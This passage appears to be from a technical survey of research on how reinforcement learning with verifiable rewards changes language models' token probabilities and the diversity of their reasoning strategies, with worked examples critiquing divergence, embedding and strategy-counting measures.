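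Sharpening of any kind should also produce low perplexity, because a model that picks the likeliest continuation more consistently generates more predictable text, whether or not that text contains a rare step. The result does show that, for these two problems, the RL-tuned model's text was not improbable throughout under the base model. Testing for rare steps requires checking the probability at each token position.

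### How many positions change

Meng and colleagues mainly compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, with two RL-tuned versions of it. One was trained with SimpleRL, a fairly conservative recipe that uses GRPO. The other was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for moving away from the base model and raises the upper clipping limit, so that a token's probability can rise further in one update. On the 2024 AIME, the base model averaged about 8%, the SimpleRL model 26% and the DAPO model 45%. They sampled 32 responses per problem from each RL-tuned model and computed JS at every position.

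The JS divergence between the two models was near zero at more than 98% of token positions under SimpleRL and more than 83% under DAPO. Changes were similarly sparse on the 2025 AIME, on graduate-level science questions, and in other models, including Mistral-Small-24B. The KL penalty can't fully explain this sparsity, because DAPO doesn't have one.

The exact share of token positions that change depends on the training recipe. Meng and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO on the same data, once with the looser clipping limit and once with a tighter one. The tighter limit left more positions unchanged but produced larger changes at the positions that changed most.

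On average, divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose a little towards the end. Meng and colleagues link the early peak to choosing how to approach the problem, and the late rise to formatting the answer and deciding to stop. Wang, Dravid and colleagues also found that KL divergence peaks at the start. Individual responses follow this pattern less closely, with isolated jumps throughout.

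The kind of word explains little about where the two models' probabilities diverge, and context matters more than the token itself. Numerals and operators mostly sat at low-divergence positions, and many reasoning words sat at high-divergence ones. But "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, even though the great majority of its occurrences showed hardly any divergence.

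The training algorithm partly explains the sparsity. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026) calculate how strongly one sampled token pushes on the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. Leaving aside clipping, the push is proportional to $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's current probability. For the same reward, a token with probability 0.1 therefore pushes 90 times as hard as one with probability 0.99. Most tokens in a mathematical text have probabilities close to 1, because the next symbol is nearly certain once a model has begun to copy an equation.

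Some of the agreement is therefore unremarkable, since any two competent models will agree on how to finish a word or copy a number. The "98% unchanged" figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, and supervised fine-tuning is the obvious one.

### RL compared with imitation

Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter base model on 42,000 example responses distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This model had many more high-divergence positions than the DAPO model, spread over the whole response, and its top candidate tokens overlapped less with the base model's. Therefore, not every kind of further training produces sparse changes.

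Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, made the comparison with the same training problems on both sides. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base and 47,000 mathematics problems. For the RL version they used GRPO, rewarding correct answers and leaving out the KL penalty. For the SFT versions, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote solutions, and the base model learned to imitate those that reached the right answer. One SFT version imitated long "thinking" responses and the other imitated ordinary ones. The figures here are for the RL version and the ordinary SFT version:

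| | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the base model, MATH subset | 0.084 | 0.372 |
| KL from the base model, instruction-following test | 0.019 | 0.283 |
| Average rank shift | 0.98 | 10.6 |
| Accuracy on the MATH subset (base model: 60.4%) | 87.8% | 77.2% |

On mathematics, the SFT model's KL divergence from the base model was more than four times the RL model's, but the SFT model improved less. The size of a shift is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps. On the instruction-following test, which is largely unrelated to the training data, the SFT model's KL divergence was about fifteen times the RL model's.

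In a puzzle about the weights of "treeks" and "squigs", 15 tokens of the RL model's response had a different rank in the base model, compared with 390 for an SFT model. These counts exaggerate the contrast if one response is much longer, and the many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively" among the SFT model's shifted tokens suggest that its response was long. Average rank shift can also mislead, because it has no upper limit. A single token that moves from 5,001st in the base model to first in the trained model adds 5 to the average of a 1,000-token response.

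In both studies the SFT examples came from a different model, whereas RL trains on the model's own responses. Some of the contrast may therefore come from the source of the training text rather than from the difference between reward and imitation. Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct responses would be a fairer comparison.

The RL figure of 0.084 is probably an average per token over the RL model's own text. If so, it adds up to 84 nats over a 1,000-token response, far more than the idealised optimum of the previous section requires. Keeping only the correct responses, in their old proportions, takes $\ln(1/p)$ nats at a base success rate of $p$, which is 4.6 nats at 1% and 13.8 nats at one in a million. Most of the difference must then come from changes in the relative probabilities among correct responses, or among wrong ones. Those changes could concern strategy, layout or choice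 of words, and the total doesn't distinguish between them.

### Old candidates and new ones

At positions where JS exceeded 0.1, Meng and colleagues checked how the base model had ranked the RL-tuned model's first choice. In about 30% of cases, it was also the base model's first choice, but with a different probability. It was among the base model's top three in more than 80% of cases under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. The base model had given it a probability below 1% at about 5% of these positions under DAPO and at almost none under SimpleRL. The researchers conclude that RLVR mostly selects among the base model's existing candidates, but that the rare cases where it makes an unlikely token the first choice may still matter for reasoning.

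In a 3,000-token response where 10% of positions exceed the threshold, 5% of those positions is 15 tokens. If the base model gives each of these tokens a probability below 1%, its chance of producing all 15 is below $10^{-30}$. Many of the 15 may be harmless variations in wording, and the base model could then reach the same solution in other words. But if even three or four are essential, ordinary sampling from the base model would hardly ever produce the solution.

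Training also seems to depend on improbable tokens. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* describes DAPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in which a top-p filter removed improbable tokens from the training samples. Even a mild filter at $p = 0.95$ lowered performance substantially, and stricter filters lowered it more. The filter also creates a mismatch between the samples and the model that learns from them, which may account for some of the drop. Still, the result counts against reading the top-three figures as evidence that rare tokens don't matter.

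How much RL raises the probability of tokens that the base model rarely produces also depends on the algorithm. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLRT, a version of GRPO in which the tokens of a correct response no longer all get the same credit. RLRT computes each token's probability with and without a correct solution in the model's context. If a token in a correct response is less probable with the solution, which may indicate that the model was taking its own approach, RLRT increases that token's credit up to a fixed limit. It treats wrong responses as GRPO does.

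The researchers then compared the trained models with the base model on 30 hard problems, each of which the base model had solved at most twice in eight attempts. At high-divergence positions, GRPO kept about 80% of the base model's top candidates, while RLRT kept about 50% of the top 20. RLRT also had more high-divergence positions, and tokens with a base probability below 0.001 became the first choice more than ten times as often under RLRT as under the other methods. Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, RLRT averaged 27.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 19.8% for GRPO.

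Kim and colleagues call this "genuinely new behavior", and for tokens they are right. The first-choice figure is stronger evidence than the overlap figure, because candidates near twentieth place often have tiny probabilities, so their order hardly matters. It is less clear whether the new tokens lead to new strategies. In a separate analysis, the tokens most typical of those that earn extra credit included "wait", "another" and "consider", which start a further attempt without determining what it contains. Models trained with the common recipes tend to choose among the base model's top few candidates, but Kim and colleagues' result establishes that this is not a limit of RL itself.

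### The direction of a change

KL and JS measure how far a distribution has moved, but not which tokens gained. The last column of the example table does contain that information. For a token $y_t$ that one of the models has actually written, the *signed log-probability difference* is

$$\Delta \log p = \ln \pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A positive value means that RL has made this token more probable, and a negative value that RL has made it less probable.

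*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* argues that this difference identifies the important changes better than divergence does. The study used the 2024 AIME and three pairs of base and RL-tuned models, including the DAPO model and Huan and colleagues' RL model. Histograms of KL divergence and entropy looked almost identical for the base model's text and the RL-tuned model's. The signed difference separated the two, with a long positive tail for the RL-tuned model's text and a long negative tail for the base model's.

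That separation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the mathematics nearly guarantees it for any two different models, whatever the reason they differ. The average signed difference is a KL divergence on the RL-tuned model's text, so it can't be negative there, and minus a KL divergence on the base model's text, so it can't be positive there. The near-identical KL histograms are more informative, since they suggest that the sparsity is not an artefact of measuring on the RL-tuned model's text.

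A replacement test supports the argument more strongly. As the base model writes a response, the RL-tuned model redraws each token that meets a chosen criterion. The test used three criteria: high entropy in the base model's distribution, high KL between the two models, and a strongly negative signed difference for the token just drawn. All three eventually raised accuracy to roughly the RL-tuned model's level, while random replacement raised it much more slowly. The signed difference needed the fewest replacements, around 10% of tokens, followed by KL and then entropy. With Huan and colleagues' model, replacing 5.4% of tokens gave 53.7% accuracy, compared with 54.6% for the RL-tuned model itself.

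The three-token example suggests one reason for the advantage. A KL criterion depends only on the two distributions, so it flags this position whichever token the base model has drawn. If that token is B, which RL favours, replacing it is unnecessary. A signed criterion with a threshold of −0.5 replaces the token only when it is A, which happens 60% of the time. The signed difference may therefore work better partly because it leaves acceptable tokens alone, rather than because it finds more important positions. A minority of token choices accounts for most of the gain whichever criterion selects them, and this is the useful result for the question of new reasoning.

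### Small shifts with large effects, and the reverse

None of these measures accounts for how a token affects the rest of the solution. Suppose a solution can open with algebra or search, and the base model picks each half the time. Algebra leads to the right answer in 90% of cases and search in 10%, so the base model's accuracy is 50%. If RL raises the probability of the algebraic opening to 80% and changes nothing else, accuracy rises to 74%. The JS divergence is only 0.05 at the opening, half the usual threshold, and zero everywhere after that, so a count of high-divergence positions would be zero.

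JS can also be large when the change in wording has no effect on the solutions. Suppose the openings "Alright" and "First" lead to the same solutions equally often. The base model opens with "Alright" once in a thousand responses and otherwise with "First", while the RL-tuned model opens with "Alright" 99% of the time. JS is then about 0.66, close to its maximum.

Readers also can't reliably tell by eye which shifts are stylistic and which affect reasoning. In token-swapping experiments by Meng and colleagues, replacements that looked interchangeable could still derail the reasoning. The "chicken" experiment by Wang, Dravid and colleagues showed that an opening such as "Okay" can act as a cue for reasoning, even though it looks purely stylistic. Testing whether "Alright" is a mannerism or a cue requires letting both models continue from it and comparing what they write.

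## Comparing the meaning of whole responses

Two responses can solve a problem the same way in different words, or start identically and then use different ideas. Researchers therefore also compare whole responses by meaning, usually with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. They have found that a model's responses to the same question become more alike during RLVR. This suggests that RL narrows the model's usual range of responses, though the narrower range can still contain something new. Embedding distances also depend on the responses' length, layout and accuracy, so a large distance between two models' responses doesn't necessarily mean that the models reason differently.

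### From responses to distances

The comparison starts with, say, 32 responses from each model to the same question, sampled at the same temperature. An embedding model, which is a neural network, turns each response into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a program scales each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. The *cosine similarity* of two responses is then the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the *cosine distance* is 1 minus the similarity. For example, the two-number lists (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.96 and a distance of 0.04.

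Pairing every base response with every RL-tuned response gives 1,024 pairs, and their average distance is the distance *between* the models. The average distance over the 496 pairs of base responses is the spread *within* the base model, and the RL-tuned model's spread is calculated the same way. The between-model distance means little without these two spreads, because even two batches of responses from the same model differ.

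An invented example shows the problem. Suppose that two responses with the same strategy are always 0.10 apart, that algebra and search are 0.50 apart, and that algebra and coordinates are 0.30 apart:

| Base model uses | RL-tuned model uses | Within base | Within RL-tuned | Between | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra and search equally | Algebra and search equally | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
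| Algebra and search equally | Only algebra | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Only algebra | Only coordinates | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The distance between the models is 0.30 every time, although RL changed nothing in the first case, removed a strategy in the second and replaced one in the third. The last column separates the three cases. It is twice the between-model distance minus the two spreads:

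$$D = 2\,\mathbb{E}[d(X,Y)] - \mathbb{E}[d(X,X')] - \mathbb{E}[d(Y,Y')]$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent responses from the base model, $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent responses from the RL-tuned model, and $d$ is the distance between two embeddings.

With cosine distance, $D$ equals the squared distance between the two models' average embeddings. This is the simplest version of a statistic called *maximum mean discrepancy*. It can be zero even when the models produce quite different responses, because the embeddings of those responses can have the same average. The *energy distance* avoids this problem by using straight-line distance in the same formula, which for embeddings of length 1 is the square root of twice the cosine distance. It is zero only if the two models' embeddings have the same distribution.

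With finite samples, $D$ will rarely be exactly zero, even for identical models. To measure how large $D$ can get by chance, a *permutation test* shuffles the labels "base" and "RL-tuned" among the 64 responses, recomputes $D$, and repeats this a few thousand times. If the real value exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, the models differ. The test should compare responses to the same question, since differences in subject matter can otherwise hide the differences between the models.

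Even then, a positive result can come from RL removing a strategy rather than adding one. In the second row of the table, $D$ is 0.20 because the RL-tuned model stopped using search. To look for additions, one can measure the distance from each RL-tuned response to its *nearest* base response. In the second row that distance is 0.10, no more than the distance between two base responses with the same strategy. In the third row it is 0.30, because no base response uses coordinates. A strategy that the base model uses only rarely could still be missing from the 32 base responses and so look new.

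### Responses become more alike during RLVR

Much of the published evidence is about how much each model's responses vary, rather than how much responses differ between models. Before RLVR, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that models trained by RL on human preferences gave less varied outputs than models trained by supervised fine-tuning.

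Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, applied Kirk and colleagues' three measures to RLVR. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps on mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with DAPO, and sampled 32 responses to each of 300 training problems at several points along the way:

- *Lexical diversity* is the number of distinct sequences of one to five tokens, divided by the number expected for text of that length.
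- *Logical diversity* comes from a model that classifies whether one response implies or contradicts another.
- *Semantic diversity* is the average cosine distance between responses to the same problem, which is the within-model spread of the table.

All three fell steadily during training with both algorithms. DAPO's looser clipping limit, which is meant to encourage exploration, did not prevent the decline.

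To find out what the responses had come to share, Zhang, Yue and colleagues looked for three-token sequences that appeared in at least half of the responses to a problem. GPT-4o sorted these into restatements of the problem, stock phrases such as "Let's denote the", and problem-specific mathematics. The mathematical sequences multiplied fastest, so the convergence was not merely a matter of stock phrases. They also counted them on problems that were not in the training set:

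| Shared mathematical sequences | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 856 | 2,240 | 3,817 | 4,673 |
| Other problems | 840 | 1,684 | 2,639 | 3,476 |

The two counts start out almost equal, and by step 200 the count for the training problems is about a third higher. But the count for problems the model never trained on also roughly quadruples, so most of the convergence carries over to them.

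When the researchers grouped the responses by the mathematical sequences they contained, most training problems had between two and four groups, so the responses did not all collapse into one solution. Of the 49 training problems, 22 (44.9%) had at most two groups, compared with 11 of the 49 other problems (22.5%). Thirty-three training problems (67.3%) and 27 other problems (55.1%) had at most four. The first difference is probably real, but the second could easily be chance. The groups are only a rough guide to strategy, because two solutions by the same method can use different notation.

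A more basic problem is that a rise in accuracy can reduce diversity by itself. Suppose that any two correct responses are 0.10 apart and that all other pairs are 0.50 apart, because there are many ways to be wrong. If accuracy rises from 25% to 80%, the average distance falls from about 0.48 to 0.24, even if the correct responses keep the same mix of strategies. Shared equations should also become more common as more responses reach the same answer. Part of the decline in the three measures could therefore come from having fewer incorrect responses.

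### Is it only the mistakes that disappear?

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted different final answers, a simpler measure that needs no embeddings. They compared the answers sampled during RL with an equal number sampled from the starting model, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. RL produced fewer different answers, even on questions it had not yet solved. Every answer to those questions was wrong, so a higher share of correct answers can't explain the difference. GRPO gets no reward signal from such questions, so the narrowing must have carried over from others. But two different methods can give the same answer, so the count doesn't directly measure the variety of reasoning.

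In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to separate meaning from wording. They collected about 20,000 responses to 235 AIME questions from a range of leading models, kept those with the right answer and split them into reasoning steps. A judge model merged equivalent steps, which turned the solutions to each question into a tree. The tree branches where solutions continue with different ideas.

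At 200 such points, they gave the same partial solution to a model before and after RLVR and sampled 128 continuations from each. The judge then grouped the continuations by meaning. The model before RLVR had already learned to imitate long reasoning examples, so this comparison isolates the RL stage:

| Change after RLVR | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of continuations in the largest group | +3.3 points | +7.0 points |
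| Average number of groups | −2.25 | −7.97 |
| Entropy over groups | −0.17 | −0.43 |

The models therefore lost variety in meaning as well as wording, although the largest group grew only modestly. The grouping seems fairly reliable, since two annotators who checked 100 of the judge's decisions found five errors.

Some of the missing continuations may still have been mistakes. Saha and colleagues tested this with mazes, where a program can check whether each move is legal. On 500 mazes, Qwen3-8B succeeded 7.6% of the time before RLVR and 13.0% afterwards. When the program blocked moves into walls, however, the model succeeded 62.6% of the time before RLVR and 39.2% afterwards. RL had taught the model to avoid illegal moves but had also made it less likely to try alternative legal routes. The loss of legal routes is harder to explain as the removal of errors, though a maze has far fewer kinds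 of route than a mathematics problem has kinds of argument.

These results support the view that RLVR concentrates a model's responses on fewer ideas. They don't rule out new ideas, since a model that dropped five approaches and gained a new one would still score lower on all the measures of spread.

### A broader study of tuned models

The spread does not always shrink evenly. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing. It samples 100 responses to each of 100 prompts per task. The study does not isolate RLVR, because instruction tuning combines several kinds of training, including imitation and learning from preferences. It is relevant here mainly for how it treats length and for the link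 it finds between uncertainty about tokens and variety of meaning.

The researchers measured *entropy rate*, the average uncertainty per token, and *semantic diversity*, the average cosine distance between responses. They fitted a statistical model of semantic diversity that controlled for length, task and model family. At the same length and an average entropy rate, tuning lowered diversity by 0.325 on a log-odds scale, which would reduce an average distance of 0.30 to about 0.24. But diversity rose more steeply with entropy rate in the tuned models, with a slope of 2.011 per standard deviation, compared with 0.688 in the base models.

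Cheng, Tian and Xu conclude that tuned models convert uncertainty into differences of meaning more efficiently. This fairly describes the steeper slope, but a steeper slope also means that diversity falls faster when entropy falls, and tuning lowered the entropy rate in all 12 combinations of model and task. Tuned models can therefore produce much less variety overall despite the steeper slope. In the example above, an entropy rate one standard deviation below average would reduce the base model's distance from 0.30 to 0.18, and the tuned model's from 0.24 to 0.04.

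### Does cosine similarity track the mathematical approach?

All the embedding results depend on the assumption that responses with similar embeddings use similar reasoning. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, had a practical reason to check this. Their training method, EVOL-RL, rewards a response for agreeing with the majority answer and adds to the reward if the embedding of its reasoning has a low cosine similarity to those of other responses. If the embeddings captured only phrasing, the model could earn the additional reward by rewording a familiar solution.

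They took 60 AIME questions with 64 responses each from a model trained with EVOL-RL. For each question, they drew some pairs of responses from the most similar third and some from the least similar third. DeepSeek-V3.2, which comes from a different developer than the embedding model, then judged whether the two solutions in each pair used the same mathematical approach. It labeled 77.2% of the similar pairs "same" and 90.6% of the dissimilar pairs "different", matching the similarity ranking for 83.9% of pairs overall.

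The similar pairs used different approaches 22.8% of the time, while the dissimilar pairs used the same approach only 9.4% of the time. These figures are evidence against Zhou and colleagues' interpretation that the embedding rarely places two distinct solutions close together. That kind of error is the more serious one for the question of new reasoning, because an RL-tuned response that lies close to a base response may still use a different idea.

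The 83.9% figure probably also overstates how well the measure works in general. The test left out the middle third of pairs, where similarity is least informative. Every response also came from the same trained model, so the responses presumably had much the same style. A base model and its RL-tuned successor can differ systematically in style, and the test does not show that the embedding ignores such differences.

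A second test by Zhou and colleagues addresses style. DeepSeek-V3.2 reworded 300 solutions while keeping every reasoning step. The reworded solutions had an average similarity of 0.834 to the originals, compared with 0.681 for other solutions to the same question. The researchers conclude that rewording moves a solution only slightly, but the corresponding distances (one minus similarity) are 0.166 and 0.319, so rewording moved a solution about half as far as replacing it with another one. If RL gave all of a model's responses a new style, the distance between the models before and after RL could be considerable even if their reasoning were identical. Subtracting the spread within each model would not remove this effect, because a consistent style increases the distance between the models but not the spread within either.

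Embeddings may also group responses by their answers. In a small example from the same study, six of eight responses to one problem answered 19 and were very similar to one another, while the two that answered 31 and 7221 were less similar to the rest. Those two may have differed because their reasoning did, but the example is consistent with the concern that rising accuracy makes responses look more alike. Comparing only correct responses avoids this problem. When Zhou and colleagues did this, the share of pairs with different approaches rose from 11.1% to 22.2% during EVOL-RL training. They compared only 25 pairs before training and 51 afterwards, but the result suggests that training need not narrow a model's range of approaches if the reward favours variety.

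### Length, layout and the choice of embedding model

Length is a particular problem when one of the models is a raw base model. Cheng, Tian and Xu found that base models often treat a prompt as unfinished text, add a short fragment and stop. For example, when asked for a creative solution to a student's problem, Llama-3.1-8B wrote another question. Some coding prompts produced empty responses until the researchers removed a closing mark that apparently signalled the end of the document. Distances between such fragments and full solutions reflect a failure to answer rather than a difference in reasoning. Very long responses are also hard to compare, because an embedding compresses each one into a fixed-length list of numbers, which can blur the differences between them.

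Tuning can also change layout. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared essays on ten topics from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and counted 28 formatting features, such as headings and lists, in the base model's essays and 5 in the tuned model's. The test was small and did not involve RLVR, but it illustrates how two versions of a model can differ visibly without any difference in reasoning.

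**Stock openings** matter in this comparison because base and RL-tuned models differ most at the start of a response, which Wang, Dravid and colleagues found whichever model had written the text. If a response is longer than the embedding model can read, the program cuts off the end, which gives the opening more weight and may remove a late change of approach entirely. One of the embedding models that Zhou and colleagues used reads at most about 8,000 tokens, but their training allowed responses of over 12,000. With that embedding model, EVOL-RL solved 39.7% of the 2024 AIME problems within 16 attempts, compared with 43.2% with the other. They attribute the difference to truncation, though the two embedding models differed in other ways too.

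The choice of embedding model can change which responses count as more diverse. Cheng, Tian and Xu found that mathematics responses were more diverse than sentence completions with one embedding model, by 0.180 on the log-odds scale, but less diverse with another, by 0.181. The effect of tuning was always negative, but its size varied from −0.149 to −0.486. Changing only the short instruction placed before each text, with the same embedding model, shrank the effect from −0.325 to −0.149. A reported distance is therefore hard to interpret by itself, and the direction of a change is more trustworthy if it is the same across several embedding models.

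To reduce these problems, a third model could rewrite both sets of responses in the same style and at similar length before they are embedded. The rewriter might correct mistakes or drop a step, so someone would have to check a sample of the rewrites.

### Comparing pairs by hand

A person can recognise the same idea in two different layouts, and can also judge which response is better, which a distance cannot express. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared responses this way for Alpamayo, a family of driving models that write a short explanation before choosing a path. The models learn first from annotated examples and then from RL. The researchers ran the versions before and after RL on the same 200 driving scenes and sorted each pair of explanations into one of six categories:

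- The explanation changed and got better.
- It changed and got worse.
- It changed from one poor explanation to another.
- It changed from one plausible explanation to another.
- It stayed the same and was correct.
- It stayed the same and was incorrect.

They also measured how far each planned path was from the human driver's path. Sideways error fell most reliably where the explanation had improved, but RL often improved the path even where the explanation had stayed the same or got worse. So, at least for these models, better results are not enough to infer better written reasoning.

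A larger automated test in the same study had more favourable results. The researchers trained their own driving model with RL that rewarded only the accuracy of the path. On about 20,000 new scenes, the share of responses in which the scene, explanation and path were all consistent rose from 27.7% to 43.4%, according to a judge model. So the explanations improved on average, even though the reward did not depend on them.

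Comparing responses by hand can also be unreliable. When four people in the study checked 100 driving explanations for consistency, they agreed moderately, averaging between 0.48 and 0.69 on *Cohen's kappa*, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 200-pair comparison used only one explanation from each version per scene. Two explanations from the same version would sometimes differ too, so some of the changes may have come from sampling rather than RL. Including same-version pairs, without telling the annotator which they were, would have shown how many.

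## Sorting responses by strategy and behaviour

Embeddings mix a response's approach with its length and style. To study the approach alone, a person or a language model can read each response, name its main idea for solving the problem, and group the responses that share one. Cheng and colleagues did this for a model before and after RL. The RL-tuned model used fewer strategies per question, but about one in eight of its responses used a strategy missing from the base model's sample. The decline is fairly well supported, but the apparently new strategies are harder to interpret because the base sample was small and the sampling settings kept some of the base model's rarer choices from appearing.

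### Counting strategies with a language model

Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B-Base with a version they had trained with GRPO for 200 steps on mathematics problems only. They chose 240 questions from six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, and sampled 16 responses to each question from each model. A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then sorted the responses in two stages.

GPT-5.6-Luna first read each response separately and described its main step and how it represented the problem, with supporting quotations. Each response got a single label, for the method behind its final answer or submitted program. A wrong or incomplete method still counted as a strategy, but a bare answer had no identifiable strategy. GPT-5.6-Luna then took all the descriptions for one question, from both models together, and grouped those with the same main idea. Algebraic simplification and exhaustive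 search counted as different strategies, but differences in notation or arithmetic slips did not make a strategy different. The descriptions left out which model had written the response and whether it was correct, which reduces the risk of bias.

The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 (95% confidence interval for the change: −0.78 to −0.38). It fell on all six benchmarks and fell most on the programming ones, although the RL training included no programming problems.

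One programming question asks for the smallest difference between two numbers in a list that are at least a given number of positions apart. Eight of the base model's 16 responses kept a sorted list and found the closest values with *binary search*, which repeatedly halves the range being searched. Six compared every pair with nested loops, and two sorted the positions by value. All 16 responses from the RL-tuned model used binary search. Comparing every pair is very slow on long lists, so RL may have removed a worse method. The overall counts include incorrect responses, so some of the average decline may also come from the loss of bad approaches.

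Giving each response only one label also affects the count. A response that starts with algebra but switches to coordinates counts only as coordinates. The count could therefore fall even if RL made the model try more methods within each response.

The reliability of the labels is uncertain. A second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, checked whether the response supported each description and whether any groups needed merging or splitting, and the researchers had failing labels corrected and rechecked. But the two models may miss the same errors, and Cheng and colleagues report no rate of agreement with human readers. Their confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of questions, because they kept the labels fixed when calculating it. The one-in-eight figure is the most sensitive to how finely the grouping model divides strategies. If the model splits one method into two variants,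 a response can count as using a new strategy when it only uses a new variant.

### What a sample of 16 can miss

Of the RL-tuned model's 3,840 responses, 487 (12.7%) used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. But a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses, and one that it uses 1% of the time has an 85% chance.

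By this standard, even the base model will produce "new" strategies. Suppose it uses one strategy 71% of the time, another 20% of the time, and nine others 1% of the time each. A sample of 16 responses then contains about 3.3 strategies on average, close to the 3.24 in the study. Another response from the same model has about an 8% chance of using a strategy that is missing from the sample.

Interpreting the 12.7% therefore requires a control that draws 16 fresh base responses to each question, groups them with the others, and counts how many use a strategy missing from the original 16. Cheng and colleagues report no such comparison. A rough estimate is possible without new samples, by checking whether each base response's strategy appears among the other 15. The 16 base responses contain 3.24 strategies on average, so at most about 2.24 strategies can appear only once, and the estimate can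 be at most about 14%. The published averages therefore don't establish that the RL-tuned model's 12.7% is above the base model's own rate. The real control figure could be much lower than 14%, since no base strategy appeared only once in the two examples that Cheng and colleagues describe.

The sampling settings could also make a modest reweighting look like a new strategy. Both models ran at temperature 0.7 with top-p truncation at 0.95. Suppose a model chooses between two strategies at a single token and gives the second a probability of 10%. The temperature lowers this to about 4%. The first token then has 96%, so truncation removes the second, and that strategy never appears, however many samples are drawn. If RL raises the original probability from 10% to 15%, the second token survives truncation and appears in about 8% of responses. Real strategies can often begin at more than one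 token, which weakens the effect, but a control at temperature 1 without truncation would avoid it.

Chance alone clearly cannot explain some of the 487 responses. In another programming question, the task is to find every position where one pattern occurs within a given distance of a second pattern. All 16 base responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 RL-tuned responses used binary search on the second pattern's positions. With 10,000 occurrences of each pattern, direct comparison can take 100 million steps, while binary search takes about 140,000, or 14 per occurrence. Since none of the 16 base responses used binary search, the 95% upper confidence bound on the base model's rate of using it is 17%. Even at that rate, the probability of 11 or more such responses in 16 would be less than 1 in 100,000, so training must have made binary search more common on this question.

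The base model could already use binary search. It had done so in half of its responses to the question about differences in a list, and RL on mathematics problems could hardly have taught it to program one. RL seems to have made the model apply the technique to a question where it had rarely or never done so before. Whether this counts as new reasoning depends on whether recognising that a technique fits is part of the strategy. For a programmer it often is, since many people who know binary search fail to see where it would help.

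A larger sample of the base model's responses would show how rare the strategy was before RL. A strategy that the model uses 1% of the time has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 responses. Much of the data for this test exists, because Cheng and colleagues had already drawn 1,024 base responses per question on some of the same benchmarks to measure pass@k.

### Finding strategies in the model's hidden states

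A language-model judge uses its own standard for what counts as the same strategy, and that standard may vary from one question to the next. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, instead looked for strategies in the *hidden states* of the model under study, which are the lists of numbers its layers compute as it processes text. They studied three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

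The researchers fed a model's responses back into it, averaged the hidden states for each response, and used a statistical method to group these averages into many small clusters. They then merged the clusters into seven candidate strategies. To check that each candidate was more than a statistical pattern, they told the model to use that strategy and tested whether its new responses moved to the expected clusters. Five of the seven passed. Plain instructions moved the responses 88% as far as complete worked examples did, and placebo instructions had almost no effect. The same families of strategies appeared at all three model sizes.

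On any one problem, a model mostly used one of the five strategies. When every response in a group failed, telling the model to use the best alternative strategy solved more problems than sampling the same number of extra responses without guidance. Cui and colleagues conclude that such failures don't necessarily mean the model lacks the ability. This seems right, though the size of the advantage depends on how they chose the "best" alternative. If four alternatives each had a 10% chance of solving a problem, and the researchers picked the best after seeing the results, the apparent success rate would be about 34%.

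Cui and colleagues then kept the original clusters fixed and followed the model through RL. They measured how far a strategy had become part of the model's unprompted behaviour, which they call *internalization*:

$$\iota_t = \frac{P_t(\text{unprompted}) - P_0(\text{unprompted})}{P_0(\text{instructed}) - P_0(\text{unprompted})}$$

Each $P$ is the share of responses in the strategy's clusters, either at the start of RL (step 0) or at step $t$. If a model uses a strategy 10% of the time unprompted and 60% when instructed, and RL raises the unprompted share to 35%, internalization is 0.5. RL increased the unprompted use of some strategies in this way. For others, the instruction lost its effect without a matching rise in unprompted use, so RL had made these strategies harder to elicit even on request. Counting only unprompted responses would not show this.

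Their measure of this loss can show a loss when the strategy is as easy to reach as before. It is the proportional fall in JS divergence between instructed and unprompted responses, minus internalization. JS shrinks faster than the gap between how often the two sets of responses use the strategy. In the example, with just two groups of clusters, the instruction still produces the strategy 60% of the time, but JS falls from 0.148 to 0.032, or by 79%. Subtracting the internalization of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.29. The measure is more reliable when unprompted use stays the same, because a fall in JS must then come from a change in the instructed responses or in the rest of the unprompted ones.

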